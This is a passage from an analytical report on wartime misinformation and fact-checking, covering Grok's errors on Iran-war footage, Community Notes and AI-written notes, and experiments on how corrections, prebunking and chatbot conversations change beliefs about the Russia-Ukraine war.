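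Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it real and cited accurate reports by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as support. The reports confirmed that something like this was happening in the city, but not that the video showed it. A text-based program would have made the same mistake with the parade rehearsal video that circulated on the first day of Russia's invasion.

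Similar errors came up in 2026. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) collects examples from the first month of the new war. ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site.

| What the picture showed | What Grok answered |
|---|---|
| A girls' school in Minab, Iran, after a missile strike on 28 February 2026 | The 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan |
| Graves for the victims in Minab | Jakarta, and a different explanation in other answers |
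| AI-generated missiles falling on Israel | In English, real footage with a specific date; in Arabic, footage linked to Gaza |
| An earlier Israeli strike in Gaza | Recent footage from Tehran |
| An AI-generated missile with a slogan about Epstein's island | A missile with the words "Death to Israel" |
| An AI-generated crowd pledging loyalty to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei | Sometimes real, sometimes fabricated |

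Brookings reports that Grok made the opposite error when it flagged videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes and fed rumours about his whereabouts. ASL19 chose its examples because they were wrong and doesn't say how many correct answers it saw.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question, which would explain why English and Arabic speakers got different answers. He recommends asking a chatbot to describe only what is visible, read any signs and list what is unclear, rather than asking questions such as "Is this real?". The answers can help a person with the steps in the first table. Tuquero, writing for PolitiFact, advises readers to check the sources a chatbot gives and never to rely only on its summary.

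In September, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) gave a more favourable account of the same war. Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations between 28 February and the ceasefire on 8 April. Grok mentioned the site three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire, it had mentioned the site 560 times in 17 languages. Many of these mentions concerned the Minab school, where 160 children and five staff members died. Factnameh began tracing the footage to the school within hours, while other posts claimed it came from Afghanistan or Pakistan.

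So Grok both misplaced the Minab footage and cited the site that had located it. The most likely explanation is that its answers depended on whether a check existed when the user asked and whether Grok found it. ASL19 counted mentions but did not measure how many of those answers were right. It also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' crawlers and 22.6% did not know whether they did. Organisations that block crawlers may be keeping their corrections out of chatbots' answers.

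*Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) summarises the best comparison for accuracy on ordinary posts, a study by Renault and colleagues. Professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked about. Grok-3 agreed with a professional on 57.9% of them, and the professionals agreed with one another on 59.3%. Either Grok was about as reliable as a professional on these posts, or the posts were so ambiguous that agreement is a poor measure of reliability.

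Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, nearly all from before the Iran war. Only about 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. They also had Perplexity check a sample, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is some evidence that Grok's verdicts were accurate, but chatbots that read the same web pages can make the same mistake. Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, reported that Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false claim about Chinese cargo planes in June 2025.

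### Before and after a check appears

Over five months in 2026, Full Fact asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about false claims and misleading pictures it was checking, both before and after its article appeared. It found 39 major errors. Before publication, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv.

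Full Fact lists far fewer errors after publication, but most are repeats. Grok still labelled the human chain real. Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, although the footage was genuine and only the caption was wrong.

The shorter list suggests that publishing helps, but Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 39. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance or to checks that other outlets published in the meantime.

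Google Lens, one of the most popular reverse image search tools for finding earlier copies of an image, now places an AI summary above its results. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information* describes searches with frames from misleading videos, including some that people had linked to Gaza, Ukraine and the India–Pakistan conflict. Some summaries gave users false information about the footage. Users who scroll past the summary may still find the original through the links below.

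### Was it posted, and did it happen?

On 30 August 2026, hours after the United States and Iran exchanged fire for the first time since July, President Trump posted a video on his platform, Truth Social, with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" Kharg is Iran's main oil export terminal. Stewart and Lawder (2026), in *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*, reported for Reuters that it was unclear whether he was making a threat or an attack was under way.

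*Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026), by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, found that Trump had really posted an AI-generated video. Other questions about the post depend on different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Trump posted the video | The post is on his official account | Supported |
| The video is real footage | Three detectors rated it as probably AI-generated; the explosions look odd, a bystander stays calm, and no official source published it | Refuted |
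| Kharg was under attack that night | No sign of an attack several hours later | Refuted |
| American forces had attacked Kharg earlier in the war | Trump announced strikes on its military targets on 13 March | Supported, if his announcement was accurate |

A claim-matching program could easily mix these up. If it stored the verdict on the Lead Stories article as "true" and later compared that article with the claim "Kharg Island is being blown to smithereens", the shared wording could lead it to confirm an attack that had not happened. A program that searched for new evidence without checking dates might find the March strikes, which MEAWW's *Did Trump predict an attack on Iran's Kharg Island in 1988?* describes. Lead Stories wrote that the island had not been attacked, which is correct for the night of the post but not for the whole war.

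The lack of reports is strong evidence that the attack did not happen, unlike in the case of the village of Volnoye, because the destruction of a terminal that handles much of Iran's oil would have been world news within hours. Al-Monitor (2026) also reported that no such attack had taken place and that Iran called the post "laughable". Vice President JD Vance described the post as a message to the Iranians, so it may not have been meant as a report.

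A false video can also accompany a real event. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison. An attack on the prison had taken place, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, according to the Oversight Board. In April 2026 people shared a video as footage of the American strike on an Iranian cargo ship, the Touska. The strike was real, but PolitiFact found that the video showed a collision between two tankers in 2025 and rated the claim False. People had already used the same video for two other false claims that spring. A reader or program that uses only the "False" rating could treat the event itself as false.

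### From paid fact-checkers to Community Notes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check posts in the United States and would rely on notes written by users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Meta also argued that the programme had led it to restrict too much ordinary political speech. Fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts, and that Meta had decided what to do with the ratings. When Vance suggested that people who speak of misinformation want to tell others what to think, Full Fact (2025) answered that checking facts does not restrict debate.

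Neither side's argument addresses fact-checkers' capacity. Meta's fact-checking programme continued outside the United States, and the Oversight Board's ruling describes how it handled one video. On 15 June 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of ruins that it presented as the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it. Meta's software sent it to the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but nobody reviewed it because the queue was too long for them to handle.

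AFP had already rated a very similar video false. Meta automatically extends a rating only to identical and nearly identical copies, and the Board thought this rule might explain why the post got no rating. The Board asked Meta to extend ratings to a wider group of similar videos, which is the kind of claim matching that saves the most work. Meta removed the page only after the Board asked who ran it.

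Community Notes, the system that Meta took as its model, began on Twitter in 2021. Volunteers write a short correction with sources, and other volunteers rate whether it is helpful. X shows the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree both approve of it. The algorithm treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

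It estimates each rater's position from past ratings, without asking about politics, and shows a note if the helpfulness part is high enough. For example, suppose raters are at either −1 or +1 and the first two parts are zero. All 18 raters at −1 approve of note A and neither of the two at +1 does, so 90% of its raters approve. The formula fits these ratings with a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.5. Eight out of ten raters at each end approve of note B, which gives it no slant and a helpfulness of 0.8. Note B scores higher, although only 80% of its raters approve.

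This rule protects the system from one-sided voting, but it limits which wartime disputes notes can settle. A note that gives the date and place of an old video can persuade both sides, but one about who fired the missile that hit a school may fail despite good evidence, because raters disagree about the war itself.

Raters take time to agree that a note is helpful. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. When a post eventually got a note that raters found helpful, the note typically came 21 hours after the post. Judging by the tweets about Ukraine that Shahi and Mejova studied, many notes would therefore arrive after most of the sharing. Grok's answers came sooner, usually within three minutes of a request, but the typical one had only 44 views, while a note appears to everyone who sees the post.

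Most posts never get a note. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, 4.9% received any note, helpful or not. The share was 7.1% for posts about war, the highest of any topic. In Wack and Warren's newer sample of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify, volunteers had written notes on 15.6%, but X displayed one on only 3.3%.

Many of the other posts did not need a correction. Of those on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X's rules do not allow it to display such notes. This matters in a war because people also doubt genuine pictures. If somebody posted that a video from Minab was filmed in Pakistan, a note could correct that claim, but no note could appear under the original video confirming that it was real.

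### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers' programs write Community Notes, while people still did all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had proposed this division of work a few months earlier. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) examined the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote up to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes written by people. Among notes that reached a verdict, war was one of the subjects on which AI had the largest advantage.

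The gap probably overstates how much better the programs write, because X gives them lists of posts that users have asked about and limits how many notes a program may submit if raters reject too many. A field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), found the opposite result: X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. X displayed the human notes in that test about twice as often as human notes in general, which suggests that the choice of posts matters a great deal. Raters marked fewer of the AI notes as unhelpful, and the AI writer was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later.

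AI has not removed the main delay, which is the wait for volunteers to rate notes. In Purnell's data, AI notes typically waited 6.0 hours for a verdict and human notes 6.3, and about 72% of the AI notes still lacked enough ratings or enough agreement. X can run more note-writing programs when a war starts, but it can't add volunteer raters at will. Brookings found that the share of notes rated helpful had fallen over time, while more notes mentioned AI. The ratings now also affect users' income. In March 2026, 404 Media reported, X said it would temporarily stop paying accounts that posted AI-generated war footage without a label. Brookings notes that X would identify such posts by file data, which people can remove, or by notes rated helpful, which are rare.

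X's own program has since become the largest writer of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it wrote 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI had written a note. The researchers work for X, but the company publishes the notes and ratings, so others can check these figures.

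The program drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, and it finds posts partly through users' replies asking "@grok is this true?". When Grok answers a question by citing a note, as it did 67 times about the airport video in 2025, the note may have been written by another version of Grok. The human raters are the only independent check in this process, and most of them probably judge whether a note seems convincing without trying to locate the video themselves.

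## What corrections change in people's beliefs about a war

Someone who has seen a false claim and then reads a correct fact-check may stop believing the claim but still support the same side in the war. It therefore matters whether an experiment measured belief in the claim or support for a side.

Messages can change opinions about war. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup (2023) surveyed 4,144 Russians a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine for *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion*. Each respondent read a short invented news story about Latvia or Georgia. In the mildest version, the country had changed the colour of its passports to look less like Russian ones. About 8% of those readers supported using force against it. In other versions, its leaders banned Russian lessons in primary schools, or called Russians weak and funded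 long-range missiles near the border. Some of these stories ended with Vladimir Putin calling the move a direct threat.

| What the story described | Support for force, all respondents | Support for force, Putin's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Language ban | 13% | 16% |
| Language ban, and Putin calls it a threat | 22% | 28% |
| Missiles near the border | 40% | 50% |
| Missiles near the border, and Putin calls them a threat | 48% | 59% |

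In another version, Putin said that he was not greatly concerned, and support for force stayed about as high as when he said nothing. That suggests fear is easier to raise than to calm, but it is little evidence about corrections. Putin's reassurance accepted that the missiles were coming, and the researchers waited until the end of the survey to tell respondents that the story was invented. They also measured opinion only once, right after a single story that nobody contradicted. Still, many respondents accepted war once they believed that a neighbour threatened them, and fact-checkers can often examine whether such a threat exists.

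*The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) tested Russia's actual justifications for the war, using surveys from the day of the invasion and from February 2024. Only some of the false claims lowered support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine. Highly emotional claims were the most likely to have an effect.

### Believing a claim and backing a side

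*Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (Porter, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of wartime fact-checks, conducted in November and December 2022. The researchers recruited 3,946 people in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine through an online survey company. Each person judged three pro-Kremlin claims, a randomly chosen number of which came with a published fact-check, unedited and in Russian. Ukrainians, for example, judged a claim that the Pentagon had acknowledged 46 American-funded biological laboratories in their country.

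People who read the fact-check rated their agreement with the claim 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale. The average would fall by about that much if one reader in five moved a single step, such as from "agree" to neutral, and nobody else moved. The effect depended heavily on the country. It would have been 43% smaller without the Ukrainian respondents, and one fact-check in Kazakhstan made readers more likely to believe the claim.

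Fact-checks did not change whom people supported. Respondents said how much they supported each side and rated Putin, Zelensky, Russia and Ukraine from 0 to 100. Those who had read three fact-checks gave much the same answers as those who had read none.

Corrections may have changed people's factual beliefs without changing their opinions of the war for several reasons. People back a side for many reasons, and losing one of them need not change their mind. Porter and colleagues can't rule out that respondents in Russia felt safer correcting a factual belief than admitting doubts about the war. In Ukraine, support for Russia was already very low, so it had little room to fall. In Estonia and Kazakhstan, the fact-checks did less to change beliefs in the first place. The five countries therefore gave researchers few chances to observe whether correcting a belief changes opinions of the war.

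The lasting effect on beliefs is also unknown. Respondents judged each claim straight after reading its check, so some may only have been repeating what they had read, and the researchers did not survey them again.

The averages are modest partly because most readers have no false belief to correct. *Study shows impact of Russian social media campaigns less pronounced* (Becker, 2024) summarises a survey of 19 countries in which 23% believed Russia's claim about biological weapons and 14% believed its claim about Ukraine's government. Few of those believers are likely to see a correction. Porter and colleagues cite American browsing data in which only 2.7% of people who read a false story went on to read the matching fact-check. If the same share applied to war claims, the 0.21-point effect would shrink to about 0.006 points when averaged over everyone who saw a claim.

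Platforms can attach a correction to the post itself. Gruzd, Mai and Soares tested such labels in *To Share or Not to Share*. In March 2023 they had 1,500 Canadian Facebook users browse a simulated feed of 50 posts about Ukraine, five of which contained false claims. One group saw the false posts without labels, another saw a "False Information" footnote under them, and the third had to click through a warning that blurred the picture. Participants who saw no labels shared or reacted approvingly to the false posts 0.90 times on average, compared with about 0.6 times for those who saw either kind of label. The blur worked no better than the footnote.

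A one-third drop in interactions would be useful on a real platform, where interactions help decide what other people see. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the labels changed anyone's beliefs, and people who believed the claims interacted with them more, whether or not the claims were labelled. Gruzd and colleagues also cite earlier research in which warnings on some false headlines made people think unlabelled false headlines were more accurate. This could be a serious side effect in a war, when most false posts are never labelled.

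### Warnings that come before the claim

Prebunking tries to prepare people before they encounter a falsehood. A typical video warns viewers that somebody may try to manipulate them, shows a mild example, and explains what is wrong with it. Jon Roozenbeek, who led experiments with such videos at the University of Cambridge, said in 2022 that they "make no claims about what is true or a fact". This helps when a claim is still contested. For example, a video about taking pictures out of context is useful before anybody has traced the picture in question.

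Google's research unit Jigsaw used the method that autumn in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Its six videos addressed two claims about Ukrainian refugees, that they were violent and that they were to blame for rising prices. According to Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, the campaign reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks within two weeks. Jigsaw says viewers became better at recognising manipulation but does not say by how much.

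In July 2024, the British company Moonshot worked with Google, Jigsaw and local fact-checkers on three humorous videos in Ukraine. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports that viewers' ability to recognise a disinformation technique and spot it in a headline improved by 8.7% on average. The largest improvement was 17.8%, for a video about astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). Moonshot reports average improvements of 5.4% for a similar campaign in Germany and 1.8% for one in Indonesia.

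Moonshot assessed its own campaign, though it used randomised surveys to compare viewers. A bigger problem is that it tested viewers on manipulative headlines, so someone who had become suspicious of every headline would also have done better. That person might then dismiss a genuine protest as astroturfing. The warnings about deepfakes in early 2022 may similarly have made people doubt genuine footage. Moonshot also did not measure what viewers believed about the war.

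### Corrections in conversation with a chatbot

Unlike a published fact-check, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular reason for believing a claim. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who strongly believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system. Their belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with 1.4 points in a control group. A single tailored message without any discussion lowered belief by 11.8 points, most of the full effect. This is encouraging for services that send one reply, such as StopFake's bot or Grok when it replies to a post.

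On the same scale, Porter's 0.21 points would be about five points. Chatbots are not necessarily that much better than articles, because people in *Just the Facts* started with very strong beliefs that had more room to weaken, while Porter's sample included people who had never believed the claims.

Old conspiracy theories are also easier to answer than new war claims, because people have been collecting evidence against them for years. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied new conspiracy theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited 472 Americans within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a model instructed to reduce that suspicion, others read a list of the known facts, and the rest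 talked to a model about something else.

Discussing the suspicion with the model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with the list. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used fewer facts and arguments than it does against old theories, and spent more time urging caution and asking what evidence would support the suspicion. Trust in the official explanation did not rise, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet.

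After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had had the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But the conversation about Kirk made no significant difference to beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

Caution would have been good advice about the Snake Island guards in February 2022. But the model in these experiments was meant to lower belief, and the same caution could lead someone to drop a true suspicion that nobody has proved yet. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people about theories they were unsure of and had a model argue for or against them. The models could also persuade people that the theories were true. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an older experiment in which 43.5%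 of people agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article after reading a version written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of those who had read nothing.

Fact-checks change few minds about the war, perhaps partly because, unlike propaganda articles, they don't argue for a side. A fact-checker who did would be harder to trust on the facts.

In the research closest to war propaganda, *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) had language models write persuasive replies to pro-Russian narratives. Five politics students at Waseda University in Japan compared 390 early versions and found emotional repetition the most persuasive. Fearmongering in an empathetic style stirred the strongest feelings, and replies that used metaphor and presented only convenient facts seemed the most likely to be shared. Fear and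 selective facts are also listed as manipulation techniques in the Ukrainian Telegram contest, so a detector trained for that contest might flag these replies as propaganda.

The researchers then refined the replies using models that imitated 18 pro-Russian users of X. The final versions weakened the narratives in an experiment on simulated readers. Nobody has yet tried them on real supporters of Russia, so this is very weak evidence that they would work.

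### When propaganda does not have to be believed

All these experiments are based on the assumption that propaganda works by making people believe something, which some scholars of Russia doubt. An essay from the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington, reports that the combined share of Russian poll respondents who said they did not support the war or avoided a direct answer rose from 40% at the start of 2023 to 48% at the end. The essay suggests that the Kremlin may not need to convince them. Avoiding the question doesn't amount to opposing the war, but it suggests that propaganda has had limited success in persuading these people.

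On one version of this view, propaganda shows people how strong the state is. An article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that television portrays an overwhelming majority as supporting Putin and so changes what Russians think their neighbours believe. Refuting a story about laboratories does not change that impression. Publishing evidence of how many people have doubts might change it, although expressing those doubts would be no safer.

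Propaganda can also give loyal citizens arguments to use. In 2022 a Russian pensioner told interviewers that the killings in Bucha were plainly fake, but he was unsure whether the town was called "Busha or Bucha". He had apparently picked up the argument without much interest in the facts. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, reports that Putin's supporters are highly susceptible to propaganda and put off by critical stories from independent media, and concludes that supplying accurate information is not enough. A debunk may take one argument away from such a person, but others are usually available.

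Propaganda may also persuade people that nobody can know the truth, as RAND's account of contradictory Russian stories suggests. In September and October 2023, researchers showed 2,949 Russians a news post from an invented Telegram channel. Some then saw a second post "debunking" the first, in the style of either an independent fact-checker or a pro-government imitator such as War on Fakes. Both kinds of debunk made people find the news less credible. A pro-government debunk of a report blaming Russia for a missile strike had about twice the effect of any other.

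The debunks did not change how much blame people put on Russia, Ukraine or the West. But they did make critics of the government, and only them, more likely to say that the conflict was too complicated to identify a culprit. Critics' agreement with that statement rose by about 0.36 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers suggest that doubt gives critics a reason to avoid a risky judgement, though they did not test this. Both the independent fact-checks and the imitations seemed to contribute to the effect.

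If propaganda aims to make people think the truth can't be known, a fact-check that ends in "it's complicated" may help the propagandist. Fact-checkers can't avoid the verdict "not enough information", but they can state plainly which parts are settled, so that a reader who learns that nobody has confirmed who holds a village doesn't conclude that nobody knows who invaded.

### Uses of a check that few people read

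Defenders of fact-checking say it can have effects without changing ordinary readers' minds. DFRLab's *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (2024) argues that exposing and ridiculing false stories damages the credibility of those who spread them. On this view, politicians and editors who expect to be checked will be more careful, and a published check remains available to anyone who needs it later.

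There is good evidence that chatbots and the companies that run them use the published record. Grok often cited Factnameh during the Iran war, some chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published, and Microsoft acted on the failures that NPR reported. A correction with few readers can therefore matter a great deal if those readers include the people who run a search engine.

There is much less evidence about politicians, and DFRLab bases its argument on experience without measuring the effect. The argument should apply best where editors, voters or courts can punish a lie. Russia's law against "fakes" threatens people who contradict the defence ministry, so a fact-check can do little to restrain the ministry. Fact-checking may therefore restrain Ukrainian and Western officials more than Russian ones. This is still useful, since readers in those countries depend on what their own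 officials tell them.

### Who the experiments leave out

Porter and colleagues ran their surveys only in Russian, so they missed Ukrainians who don't speak it. Their respondents were younger than the population and had to have internet access. DFRLab describes audiences in the occupied parts of Ukraine as cut off from real sources of information, and online surveys probably can't reach many of them. None of the experiments on war claims took place in Iran, Israel, Gaza, India or Pakistan, where people have relied on chatbots and user-written notes in the wars since 2023. There are also no comparable experiments for Latin America, although Russian operators have campaigned there against Ukraine.

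Almost all the corrections dealt with claims that favour Russia, yet people are most inclined to believe falsehoods that favour their own side. In an experiment reported in *Information battleground*, run before the full-scale invasion, Ukrainians who perceived more conflict with Russia were more likely to endorse false news that made Russia look bad. In *Evaluation of misinformation among pro-Ukrainian Latvians*, about 115 people rated pro-Ukrainian falsehoods as considerably more accurate than pro-Russian ones, with averages of 3.05 and 1.99. Porter and colleagues found some of their largest effects among Ukrainians who read that Russian claims were false. Nobody has run the same test with a claim that Ukrainians had reason to want to be true, such as the Ghost of Kyiv.
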